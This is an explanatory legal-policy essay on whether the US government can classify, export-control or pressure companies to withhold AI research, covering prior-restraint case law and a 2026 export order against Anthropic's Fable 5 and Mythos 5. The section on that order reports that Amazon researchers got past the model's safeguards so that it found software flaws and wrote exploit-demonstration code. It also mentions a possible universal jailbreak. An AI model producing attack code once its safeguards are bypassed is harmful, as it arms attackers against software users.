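*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers how Congress could close this gap with a statute modeled on the Atomic Energy Act. Certain agencies could classify types of AI research, including research done outside government, and publishing classified research would carry penalties similar to those for other classified information. The aim would be to keep dangerous methods from malicious groups and rival states. Mark and Scher, who both work at organizations concerned with AI risk, call this a sound policy but do not say that it should take priority.

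Mark and Scher argue persuasively that a president couldn't classify private AI research without Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political significance, and no existing law clearly authorizes anyone to classify this research. The Defense Production Act, which presidents use to direct industrial supplies toward national defense, is meant to secure resources rather than restrict knowledge. Congress would also have to exempt the new agency from much of the usual rule-making procedure. Approval to collect information from companies can alone take more than 200 days, a large part of the time a frontier model stays at the frontier. Mark and Scher consider the First Amendment the largest obstacle to classifying research.

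They argue that the nuclear approach worked, noting that only nine countries are confirmed to have nuclear weapons and that no non-state group is widely reported to have one. They concede that secrecy's contribution may be indirect, which is sensible because a group that knows how to build a bomb still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Congress came to rely less on secrecy. In the 1954 act, it supported helping other countries build reactors and relied on safeguards to stop them from diverting the technology to weapons.

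A born-secret rule also requires people to recognize a secret when they create one. Nuclear researchers generally know whether they are working on weapons, enrichment or reactors. An AI researcher who finds a better way to train a small speech-recognition program may not know that it would also speed up the training of a frontier model. A definition broad enough to cover that discovery would cover much of computer science. Congress could instead restrict only methods that greatly reduce training costs. But researchers often learn how much a method saves by testing it and discussing the results with colleagues, and by then many uncleared people would know about it.

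The nuclear statute also passed when the government already ran almost the whole field. Quist recounts that physicists started the secrecy in 1940, withholding papers on fission without any government order. The wartime bomb project then brought their work under Army control. Most of the people who knew the secrets worked for the government or its contractors, under its rules. When private companies wanted to build power reactors, the Commission created access permits in 1955 to let them use restricted data. An AI statute would instead have to impose secrecy on companies that already have the knowledge, sell products based on it and employ foreigners.

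*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison commonly object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private organizations do much of the research. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. A general born-secret rule looks like such a policy. A narrower law might work better if it let officials temporarily restrict specific findings, such as practical attacks on widely used ciphers. Someone would have to decide each case, and researchers would at least know when the law applied to them.

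### Chips in place of uranium

If the scarcity of material did much to limit nuclear weapons, controlling computing chips might do the same for AI. Several of the proposals that Hatz reviews take this approach. One of them, "Chips for Peace", is named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" program. It would have participating countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that don't join.

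The comparison works best for training. Advanced chips are physical objects that governments can count and license, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. A rival that learns a secret training method but lacks chips can't make full use of it, much as a country with a bomb design can't build one without fissile material. But chips have many ordinary uses, so restricting them costs far more in lost trade than restricting highly enriched uranium. Customers can also rent chips over the internet without possessing them.

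Better methods also weaken chip controls. A leaked method that halves the number of chips needed for a given model helps a rival as much as doubling its chips would. Mark and Scher acknowledge that progress in algorithms and hardware may eventually let developers build capable AI without huge data centers. Chip controls can therefore reduce the damage from a leaked training method only temporarily.

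They offer less protection for weights, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. They offer almost no protection for a mathematical proof, which anyone with enough expertise can read and build on once it is published. Using the proof to break real encryption might still take a lot of computing power.

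## Free speech as a limit on research secrecy

If Congress made some AI research secret, or if a president without such a law tried to stop a laboratory from publishing, the dispute would probably end up in court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". American judges are more hostile to prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is spoken or published, than to punishment afterward.

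The argument that the government can't stop a private researcher from publishing an AI result starts from the claim that research papers and source code are speech, and that model weights may be too. Courts presume that a prior restraint on speech is invalid, and only proof of grave and immediate harm can overcome that presumption. Parts of this argument rest on Supreme Court rulings, and other parts on rulings that courts later withdrew or never finished reviewing.

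### Papers, code and weights

There is little doubt that the First Amendment protects research papers. The opinion in the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, quotes a 1957 Supreme Court ruling that gives full protection to ideas about "the advancement of truth, science, morality, and arts". The most radical objection came from the legal scholar Robert Bork, who argued in 1971 that the Constitution protects only political speech. Mark and Scher raise a more practical objection, that courts may protect corporate research less than university research. That seems doubtful for a theorem, because commercial speech, the less protected category, mainly covers advertising, and a mathematical proof doesn't offer anything for sale.

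A paper probably has the same First Amendment protection if an AI model wrote it. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that a person produces with a model as that person's speech, and they note that the First Amendment also protects people who want to read it. They doubt that the model itself has any rights, but a laboratory wouldn't need the model to have rights in order to publish its proof.

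The law on source code comes from two disputes over export rules. In the 1990s, the government treated posting encryption code on the internet as an export that required a license, although anyone could export the same code printed on paper. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, sued in 1995. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and had no doubt that requiring a license to publish equations would raise the same constitutional problem.

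Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs fell under the export rules. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

The best objection to protecting code as speech is that code also does things. The dissenting judge in Bernstein's case called encryption code a tool for building a machine, and said that most people who want the code want to use it rather than discuss it. The law treats code as both expression and tool, since an author can copyright it like a book and patent it like a machine, as *Code as Speech* points out. The majority replied that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this surely wouldn't let the government censor speech.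 That reply is stronger now that AI models turn plain English instructions into working programs. If text lost its protection whenever a machine could act on it, much ordinary prose would lose it too. But a government lawyer could use the same fact to argue that a clear description of an attack is now almost as dangerous as the finished program.

The Sixth Circuit held that free speech protects code even though code also performs a function, but that courts should consider that function when deciding how far the government may regulate it. The government must show that it has an important interest, that the harms it cites are "real, not merely conjectural", and that the regulation would actually reduce them. The court accepted that national security can outweigh free speech.

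Both rulings have less force than people often assume. In September 1999 a majority of the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear Bernstein's case and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial court. According to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003), a government lawyer then promised that the government would not enforce several parts of the new rules, and the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether they were constitutional. So the panel's opinion binds no court. *Junger* binds the lower federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but not those in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The judges in *Junger* also left open whether the export rules were valid and sent the case back, because the government had amended the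 rules.

Even less case law supports First Amendment protection for weights. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one at a time and the numbers instruct a machine rather than a person. They compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, and write that the Ninth Circuit denied it protection, but the panel expressly left that question open. Their comparison is reasonable, but no ruling supports it.

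The best argument that weights are speech is that researchers study them to learn how models work and publish them so that others can check the results. A developer could add that a language model's sole function is to produce language. However, most people download weights to run the model. A court that accepted the arguments for treating weights as speech would probably treat them like Junger's programs, which the government can regulate if it has good evidence of danger. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had not ruled on whether software or the output of language models is speech.

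### The presumption against prior restraint

The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state law that let courts shut down a newspaper as a public nuisance if it regularly published "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" material. Minnesota had used the law against the *Saturday Press*, a scandal sheet that had attacked Minneapolis officials and Jews in nine issues in 1927. The Court reasoned that the main purpose of guaranteeing a free press was to stop the government from banning publication in advance. Officials could still sue for libel afterward. The justices allowed for "exceptional cases", mainly in wartime, when a government might stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops.

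Forty years later, the government tried to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in a few paragraphs that there is a "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint and that the government had not overcome that presumption.

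The justices gave their reasons separately. Justices Black and Douglas thought the First Amendment forbade any ban of this kind. Justice Stewart believed that some of the documents should stay secret, but wrote in *New York Times Co. v. United States* that he couldn't be certain their disclosure would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher present this standard as the Court's test, as many others do, but only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion, so future judges could adopt a looser standard without overruling anything.

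Courts might uphold a ban on publishing AI research if Congress had passed a law on the subject. In the Pentagon Papers case, the government relied on the president's inherent powers and cited no statute authorizing a ban, and Justices Black and Douglas counted this against it. Mark and Scher also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. That ruling gives more support for stopping a laboratory from assisting a named enemy than for banning a paper addressed to everyone.

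Congress could also require researchers to get a license before publishing. Courts accept licensing of speech only with safeguards, including a short fixed deadline for the decision and quick review by a judge. The panel in Bernstein's case found that the export rules had neither. Officials were supposed to decide within 90 days, but the deadline no longer applied if they referred the application to the president, and an applicant couldn't challenge a refusal in court. The opinion no longer has any force, but it is useful to anyone drafting an AI licensing law because it identifies mistakes to avoid.

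The presumption applies to bans imposed before publication, so the government may still be able to prosecute someone afterward. Douglas noted that one section of the espionage laws explicitly makes it a crime to *publish* certain material about cryptography. That section covers only classified information, and a private laboratory's own discovery normally isn't classified.

### The hydrogen bomb article

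In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, believed that secrecy about nuclear weapons protected nobody and kept citizens from debating them properly. The magazine sent the text to the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was restricted data, which nuclear law treats as secret from the moment it is created, and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

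Judge Robert Warren temporarily halted publication the next day. His later opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, describes a dispute between experts. The defendants said that Morland had used only information that any diligent person could find. *The United States vs. The Progressive* reproduces a supporting affidavit, which argues that competent scientists could work out the secret from public documents. The government answered that public facts can become a secret when someone puts them together. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the design in the article did not appear in the public literature, and Warren agreed.

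Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it takes heavy industry and a team of talented scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He recalled that French physicists in the 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of the nuclear chain reaction, and that no nuclear physicist had noticed the mistake for about a year.

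Warren decided the case on a "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but the error could be corrected later, whereas wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He compared publishing the article to publishing troop movements in wartime. He distinguished it from the Pentagon Papers because they were historical and, most importantly in his view, because a statute protected nuclear secrets. In his formal conclusions, he went further and stated that he could have banned the article even without the statute.

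This reasoning could justify restrictions in many other cases. Warren did not estimate how likely the article was to lead to a nuclear war, and almost any restriction looks justified when compared only with annihilation. Government lawyers could make the same argument about a paper on training AI models by describing a sufficiently terrible future model. The idea that someone can create a secret by combining public facts would also be awkward to apply to AI models, which routinely combine public facts.

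Before issuing a longer ban, Warren offered the parties mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The mediation never took place, and he issued a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until a court makes a final decision. While the case was on appeal, the *Press Connection*, another Madison newspaper, published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its suit, so no court made a final decision. *The Progressive* had wanted a ruling, and its own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, describes the staff as resisting the government's attempt to avoid one. The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, and the article appeared in the November issue.

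The case is therefore a weak precedent. It is one trial judge's preliminary decision, no appeals court reviewed it, and it binds no other judge. It still gives some idea of what a judge might do when cabinet secretaries warn of catastrophe, as the secretaries of state and defense did here.

### Bans on research, foreign access and products

Instead of banning publication, a government that wants to contain AI knowledge could forbid the research itself, keep foreigners from seeing it, or stop a company from releasing a product. A court might judge each of these differently.

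A ban on doing research is the hardest to assess, and none of the rulings above settles how courts should treat one. Training a model uses chips and electricity, and Mark and Scher put hardware outside the First Amendment, so a limit on large training runs looks like ordinary industrial regulation. But number theory is mostly thinking and writing, so if Congress forbade companies to look for weaknesses in ciphers, a judge would have good reason to treat the law as a publication ban that takes effect before there is anything to publish.

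Restrictions on foreign access are easier to defend, since the researcher can still publish at home and the government has wide powers over foreign affairs. Mark and Scher describe a 2008 case in which an engineer was charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software. He argued that code is speech, but a federal court in Arizona let the charges stand. The distinction between foreign access and publication at home fails if the rules treat any open publication as an export, as they did for Bernstein and Junger, because the government would then be banning both.

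The government has the most freedom to restrict products. A company that can't sell access to a model can still write about it, and courts have long allowed licensing of dangerous or complicated goods. Mark and Scher point to a Second Circuit ruling from 2000 that upheld a registration requirement for sellers of software that gave trading advice. Open-weight models are the difficult case because releasing the product means publishing the weights.

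### A proof that weakens a common cipher

Suppose a private laboratory proves that a widely used cipher is easier to break than anyone thought, and the government asks a court to block publication of the proof. The proof is speech, even if the laboratory wrote it in a formal language so that a computer could check it. No existing secrecy statute covers the proof, so the government would have to rely on the president's inherent powers, as it did unsuccessfully with the Pentagon Papers.

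Much would then depend on how practical the attack is. A proof can cut the computation needed to break a cipher a thousandfold and still leave the cipher beyond the reach of any existing computer, so the damage wouldn't be immediate. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI that their discoveries pose no immediate threat to the public would help a laboratory's lawyers in a case about those weaknesses. The government could answer that foreign spies have stored encrypted messages and will read them when the attack becomes practical. That harm would be irreparable but not immediate. A method that could expose military communications next week with little computation would be much closer to the troopship example.

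People can also replace a flawed cipher, unlike a hydrogen bomb. Cryptographers would want the full proof to check whether the replacement has the same flaw. This gives the laboratory a better answer than *The Progressive* had when Warren asked why the public needed technical details. The government would reply that a warning is enough for most users, and might ask the court to remove only the method, much as it asked the magazine for deletions. The government would also have to consider that suing would reveal to every rival that the method works.

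Under existing precedent, the laboratory should win the right to publish a theoretical proof. It could well lose a case over a program that carries out the attack, since *Junger* lets judges give weight to what code does. Its position would be weaker if its researchers had signed government secrecy agreements covering the work, because courts generally enforce such agreements. That may be part of the appeal of the clearance rule the NSA is reportedly considering.

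Even a laboratory with a strong case could lose valuable time. One estimate puts Chinese models 90 days behind American ones, and a temporary order as long as the one against *The Progressive* would delay a paper by more than twice that. The government could therefore get most of the delay it wanted even if it lost the case or dropped it.

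## Export controls on models and technical knowledge

Export law lets the government stop a laboratory from sharing its work with foreigners by requiring a license, without first winning a lawsuit. The laboratory has to obey while it challenges the requirement. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used this power to restrict two of Anthropic's models, through a private letter that took effect the day it arrived.

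### How an export law reaches knowledge

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS keeps a list of controlled items and the countries to which exporting each one requires a license. An unlisted item may also need a license if it is going to a dangerous user or will be used for a dangerous purpose.

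The regulations control goods and also "technology", which is information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A staff guide, the University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)*, counts blueprints, formulas, training and "working knowledge" as technology. An algorithmic insight in a researcher's head can therefore qualify.

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), exports include sending technology out of the United States in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Officials call the second kind a deemed export, because the law treats the information as having gone to that person's own country. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guidance page from a national laboratory in California, counts letting a foreign colleague read a specification, discussing it aloud, and hands-on training as releases. BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts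 permanent residents and "protected individuals", a group that includes refugees.

Exclusions for published information and fundamental research keep most academic science outside the regulations. The BIS page defines fundamental research in nearly the same words as the Reagan directive of 1985, though the current regulation also names mathematics. The fundamental research exclusion no longer applies if the researchers have accepted restrictions on their results for commercial or national security reasons. A laboratory that agrees to withhold a mathematical finding at an agency's request may therefore bring the finding within reach of export controls, and Commerce could then require a license before the laboratory's foreign staff see it.

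Unlike the secrecy statutes, export control leaves Americans free to share the information with each other. A company can also usually escape export control by publishing the information, because the regulations do not cover public information. Encryption software is a partial exception, left over from disputes about its export in the 1990s.

### A foreign researcher at an American laboratory

Suppose a Chinese citizen on a work visa joins a frontier AI laboratory in San Francisco. A colleague wants to use a whiteboard to explain a secret method that halves the number of chips needed to train a frontier model.

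The new researcher is a foreign person under the rules, so the conversation would count as releasing the method to China. In most cases the colleague can still go ahead without a license, because general methods for training AI models aren't on the control list. If BIS added the method to the list or sent the laboratory a letter about it, the laboratory would have to apply for a license before the conversation. In the meantime, it would have to keep the researcher away from meetings and code that would reveal the method.

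BIS treats the export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the researcher had become a permanent resident of Canada before moving to California, the same explanation would be an export to Canada, for which BIS requires far fewer licenses. If the researcher had an American green card, it would not count as an export at all. The rule is therefore a crude test of loyalty, since it can exclude a Chinese student who intends to stay for life but doesn't affect an American who is secretly working for China.

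If the laboratory had described the method in a public paper, no one would need a license. A university group that planned to publish could probably rely on the fundamental research exclusion during the work. A company that keeps the method as a trade secret can't use either exclusion, so the commercial secrecy normal at frontier laboratories also exposes their work to export control.

The researcher might also invent a better version of the method. The researcher wouldn't need a license to do that, and telling American colleagues about it isn't an export. But the laboratory might need a license to show the researcher what those colleagues then did with it. Taking the controlled method home to Beijing would be an ordinary export, even if the researcher carried it only in memory.

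### The rule on model weights

BIS first placed model weights under export control in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule mostly governed which countries could buy advanced chips, but it also required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more calculations. Few if any models had reached that threshold at the time. The rule did not cover open-weight models.

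The definition of a deemed export covers source code "but not object code", and Mark and Scher compare weights to object code. If the regulations had not listed weights by name, a laboratory could have argued that giving its weights to a foreign employee released nothing the law controls. Weights are a better target for export control than insights, because a company knows when it sends a file abroad.

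The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. Commerce said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, a Just Security analysis by a former State Department legal adviser. Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, but a year later *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, still described it as a rule that the administration had chosen not to enforce.

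In a policy statement the same month, BIS (2025) warned that a company might need a license to give others access to advanced chips for training AI models if the models could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries. Just Security notes that access to Anthropic's models was still free of export controls at the start of June 2026. No general rule on models is known to have followed.

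### The order to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards passed requests about hacking and most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model. Mythos 5 had weaker restrictions on cybersecurity work and went only to selected organizations that defend important software. Anthropic warned that it was probably impossible to rule out a "universal jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards that works across a wide range of tasks. It also disclosed that the British government's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test.

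A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report.

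The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, as an is-informed letter, a private notice that one company needs an export license for a given item. Commerce often sends such letters to chip makers about particular Chinese customers. This one, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

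The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, which restricted research because they could no longer use or study the company's best models at work. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so that evening it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government probably did not want some of the consequences. The British institute lost access to the models while it was testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had to find every place they used it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned such companies that they could commit a deemed export if their software automatically passed a foreign employee's request to a controlled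 model.

Two days after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. The administration maintained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). That claim is hard to judge without knowing when anyone told Anthropic about the concerns. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Commerce when the company was told and whether officials had first given it a chance to fix the problem, according to *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office. They requested an answer by June 26, but no public reply is known.

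On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter allowing a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a license. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under export controls. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, which makes sense if the government was worried about who was using the model, because Commerce could check a short list of organizations but not the public.

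Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company had promised the government expanded early access to major new models, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats these commitments as the reason Commerce dropped the license requirement. Anthropic says the commitments partly extend existing work.

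If the controls ended in exchange for the commitments, Commerce used a compulsory power to obtain the kind of early access that Executive Order 14409 calls voluntary. The public evidence doesn't show whether this happened, because neither side has published the terms on which the controls ended. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) calls the affair a "pickup game" in which the government and the company made up the rules as they went along.

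### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

The letter said that officials saw a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. It gave no specifics, but the worry is easy to understand. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. A foreign service that got past the safeguards would have a very good hacking tool for the price of a subscription.

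Anthropic answered that the reported bypass gave nobody that tool. Its first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), called the finding narrow and the flaws it exposed minor and already known. The company later tested other models on the same material and reported that several weaker ones could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried could produce the one demonstration of an attack, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If a Chinese model can do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from China's military because of this finding achieves little.

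Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for the government to check. Anthropic also says CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, examined the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. The government could still argue that one gap in the safeguards made others more likely, and the British institute's progress before the launch gives that argument some support. The argument justifies more testing, and perhaps a short pause, but it doesn't explain why Commerce restricted only Anthropic, which says every company's safeguards have similar gaps.

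Some observers suspected that the government had another motive and was singling Anthropic out. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War had responded by labeling it a supply-chain risk. Just Security mentions the speculation and suggests that Commerce could end it by explaining the threat. The quick reversal of the export order is some evidence that the government wasn't acting on a grudge, but a published standard would be better evidence either way.

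Anthropic's statement of June 12 says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in a statute. But it also warns that if the government recalled every model over a narrow bypass, no frontier company could release anything.

### The two legal grounds

According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce place interim controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The statute expressly allows Commerce to impose an interim control by telling one person that they need a license, so it could do this by letter. The legal weakness is that section 4817 calls for the government to identify the technology first, through consultation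 between agencies and public notice. The four House members asked whether Commerce had done this and, if not, what entitled it to skip the step.

The second ground comes from the regulations. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up with military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, so the license requirement comes close to a ban.

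The section covers exports to the intelligence organizations of these countries' armed forces, whatever the intended use. It also covers exports to anyone who would use the item to develop, make, operate or maintain weapons and other listed military items in support of such an organization. Civilian spy agencies fall under a different section. A Chinese military intelligence officer who asked Fable 5 to find flaws in a power company's software would be the kind of user the section is meant to stop. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

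### Whether remote use is an export

Anthropic's customers never receive the model, which runs in a data center and sends back answers to the requests they type. For 17 years BIS had told companies that services of this kind aren't exports. Its first opinion, BIS (2009), covered renting out computing power. The software trade group BSA (2023) quotes its reasoning that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A third opinion, BIS (2014), covered programs that customers use online without downloading them. Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* summarizes its conclusion that letting someone use controlled software in the cloud doesn't export the software to them.

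These opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reasonably takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't have this power yet, though legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency already claims.

The government can fairly reply that an AI model differs from rented computing power. A customer who rents a computer supplies the program and the data, whereas a model's answer can contain knowledge the customer never had. An analysis in Lawfare points out that if a model explains how to carry out a cyberattack, the explanation may itself be controlled technology, and it crosses the border when a customer abroad reads it. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, adds that export law has always covered intangible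 technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability the law exists to control.

This is the best argument for the order, but it supports a much narrower one. Most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with attacks, and a customer in Toronto who gets help with a contract isn't receiving military technology. A ban on all foreign use makes sense only if the safeguards can't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, so the dispute again depends on how serious the Amazon finding was.

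Treating the model itself as technology raises a related problem. Information counts as technology only if it helps people develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter named no such item. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time Commerce had claimed control over a model separately from its weights or source code.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software, since Fable 5 was available to the public. This seems doubtful, because the public could use Fable 5 but couldn't copy it. The argument still puts the government in an awkward position. If using a model over the internet counts as receiving the software, Anthropic had arguably published it to hundreds of millions of people. Otherwise, Anthropic wasn't exporting the software to its customers at all.

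### The worldwide scope

The military intelligence rule names ten countries, but the order covered all other foreign countries as well. Officials can defend some of this by pointing to diversion, the risk that a buyer in a friendly country passes an item on. Online services do face this risk, because a Russian officer can pose as a customer in Portugal. But the rule refers to specific exports, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to cover every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Diversion also doesn't explain why the order left Americans free to use the models, since they can pass on an answer as easily as Canadians can.

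Commerce could avoid most of these objections by writing a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS define the technical features that worry it and publish them in its temporary category for newly controlled items. Companies could then check a model against the definition before release. Rivals could also learn from the definition which capabilities the government fears most, though that seems a minor drawback when the capability is hacking.

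### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The first legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It had built its product on Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers who work from Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, asking the judge to cancel the order and saying it would also seek a temporary block. In its complaint, the company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company that loses ground during a suspension can't win it back later. Anthropic is not a party to the case.

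Legion argues that the order exceeded the government's powers under several laws, including the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It has to argue this partly because that act exempts export decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Legion must therefore show that Commerce did something that no law allowed or that violated the Constitution, not just that it acted unreasonably or explained itself badly.

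The government removed the controls a week after Legion sued. Courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to block, although they sometimes continue if the government could easily repeat what it did. Legion could argue that the case should continue because Commerce has never conceded that the order was unlawful. No ruling in the case is known, and no court has decided whether using an AI model over the internet counts as an export.

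## Research withheld at a government's request

Voluntary restraint means that researchers delay work or withhold results because someone asked them to, not because a law, contract or license required it. A government can make such a request even where it has no legal power to forbid the research. The request isn't binding, unlike an export license requirement, which binds a company the day it arrives, but it can stop the same research. The restraint lasts only as long as everyone who could publish the result agrees not to.

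### When a request stops being voluntary

A company can treat a request from an agency with no power over it as advice, but it has to guess the consequences of refusing an agency that can delay a product, cancel a contract or demand a license.

American courts have distinguished persuasion from coercion in cases unrelated to science. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors about titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers asked them what they had done about the titles. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional censorship. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously let a gun-rights group sue a New York regulator it accused of pressing insurers to drop the group. Officials may argue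 for what they want, but they may not suppress speech by threatening to use their powers. Judges consider the official's wording and power over the recipient, any mention of consequences, and whether the recipient took the message as a threat.

The NSA's power over an AI laboratory is easy to show. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models, and in June 2026 another part of the same government forced Anthropic to suspend two models. Nobody has published the wording of the NSA's reported request. A laboratory that complied would also have to be willing to sue, since people who wanted to read the withheld research would struggle to sue in its place. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people who blamed federal officials for the removal of social media posts lacked standing, because they couldn't trace the removals to official pressure rather than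 to the companies' own policies.

A more practical test is to look for anyone who refused, and at what happened to them. The table compares four episodes.

| Episode | Who asked | What researchers withheld | Who didn't go along | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, 1939–42 | Other physicists, then a committee of American scientists | Measurements and papers on chain reactions and plutonium | Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris | A few weeks in 1939; from 1940 until wartime classification replaced it |
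| Cryptography, 1977–81 | The NSA | Very little; some authors let the agency read papers first | George Davida, and authors who never sent papers in | Loosely, through the 1980s |
| Bird flu, 2011–12 | A US government advisory board | The methods in two papers | Experts at a World Health Organization meeting, who advised full publication | About three months |
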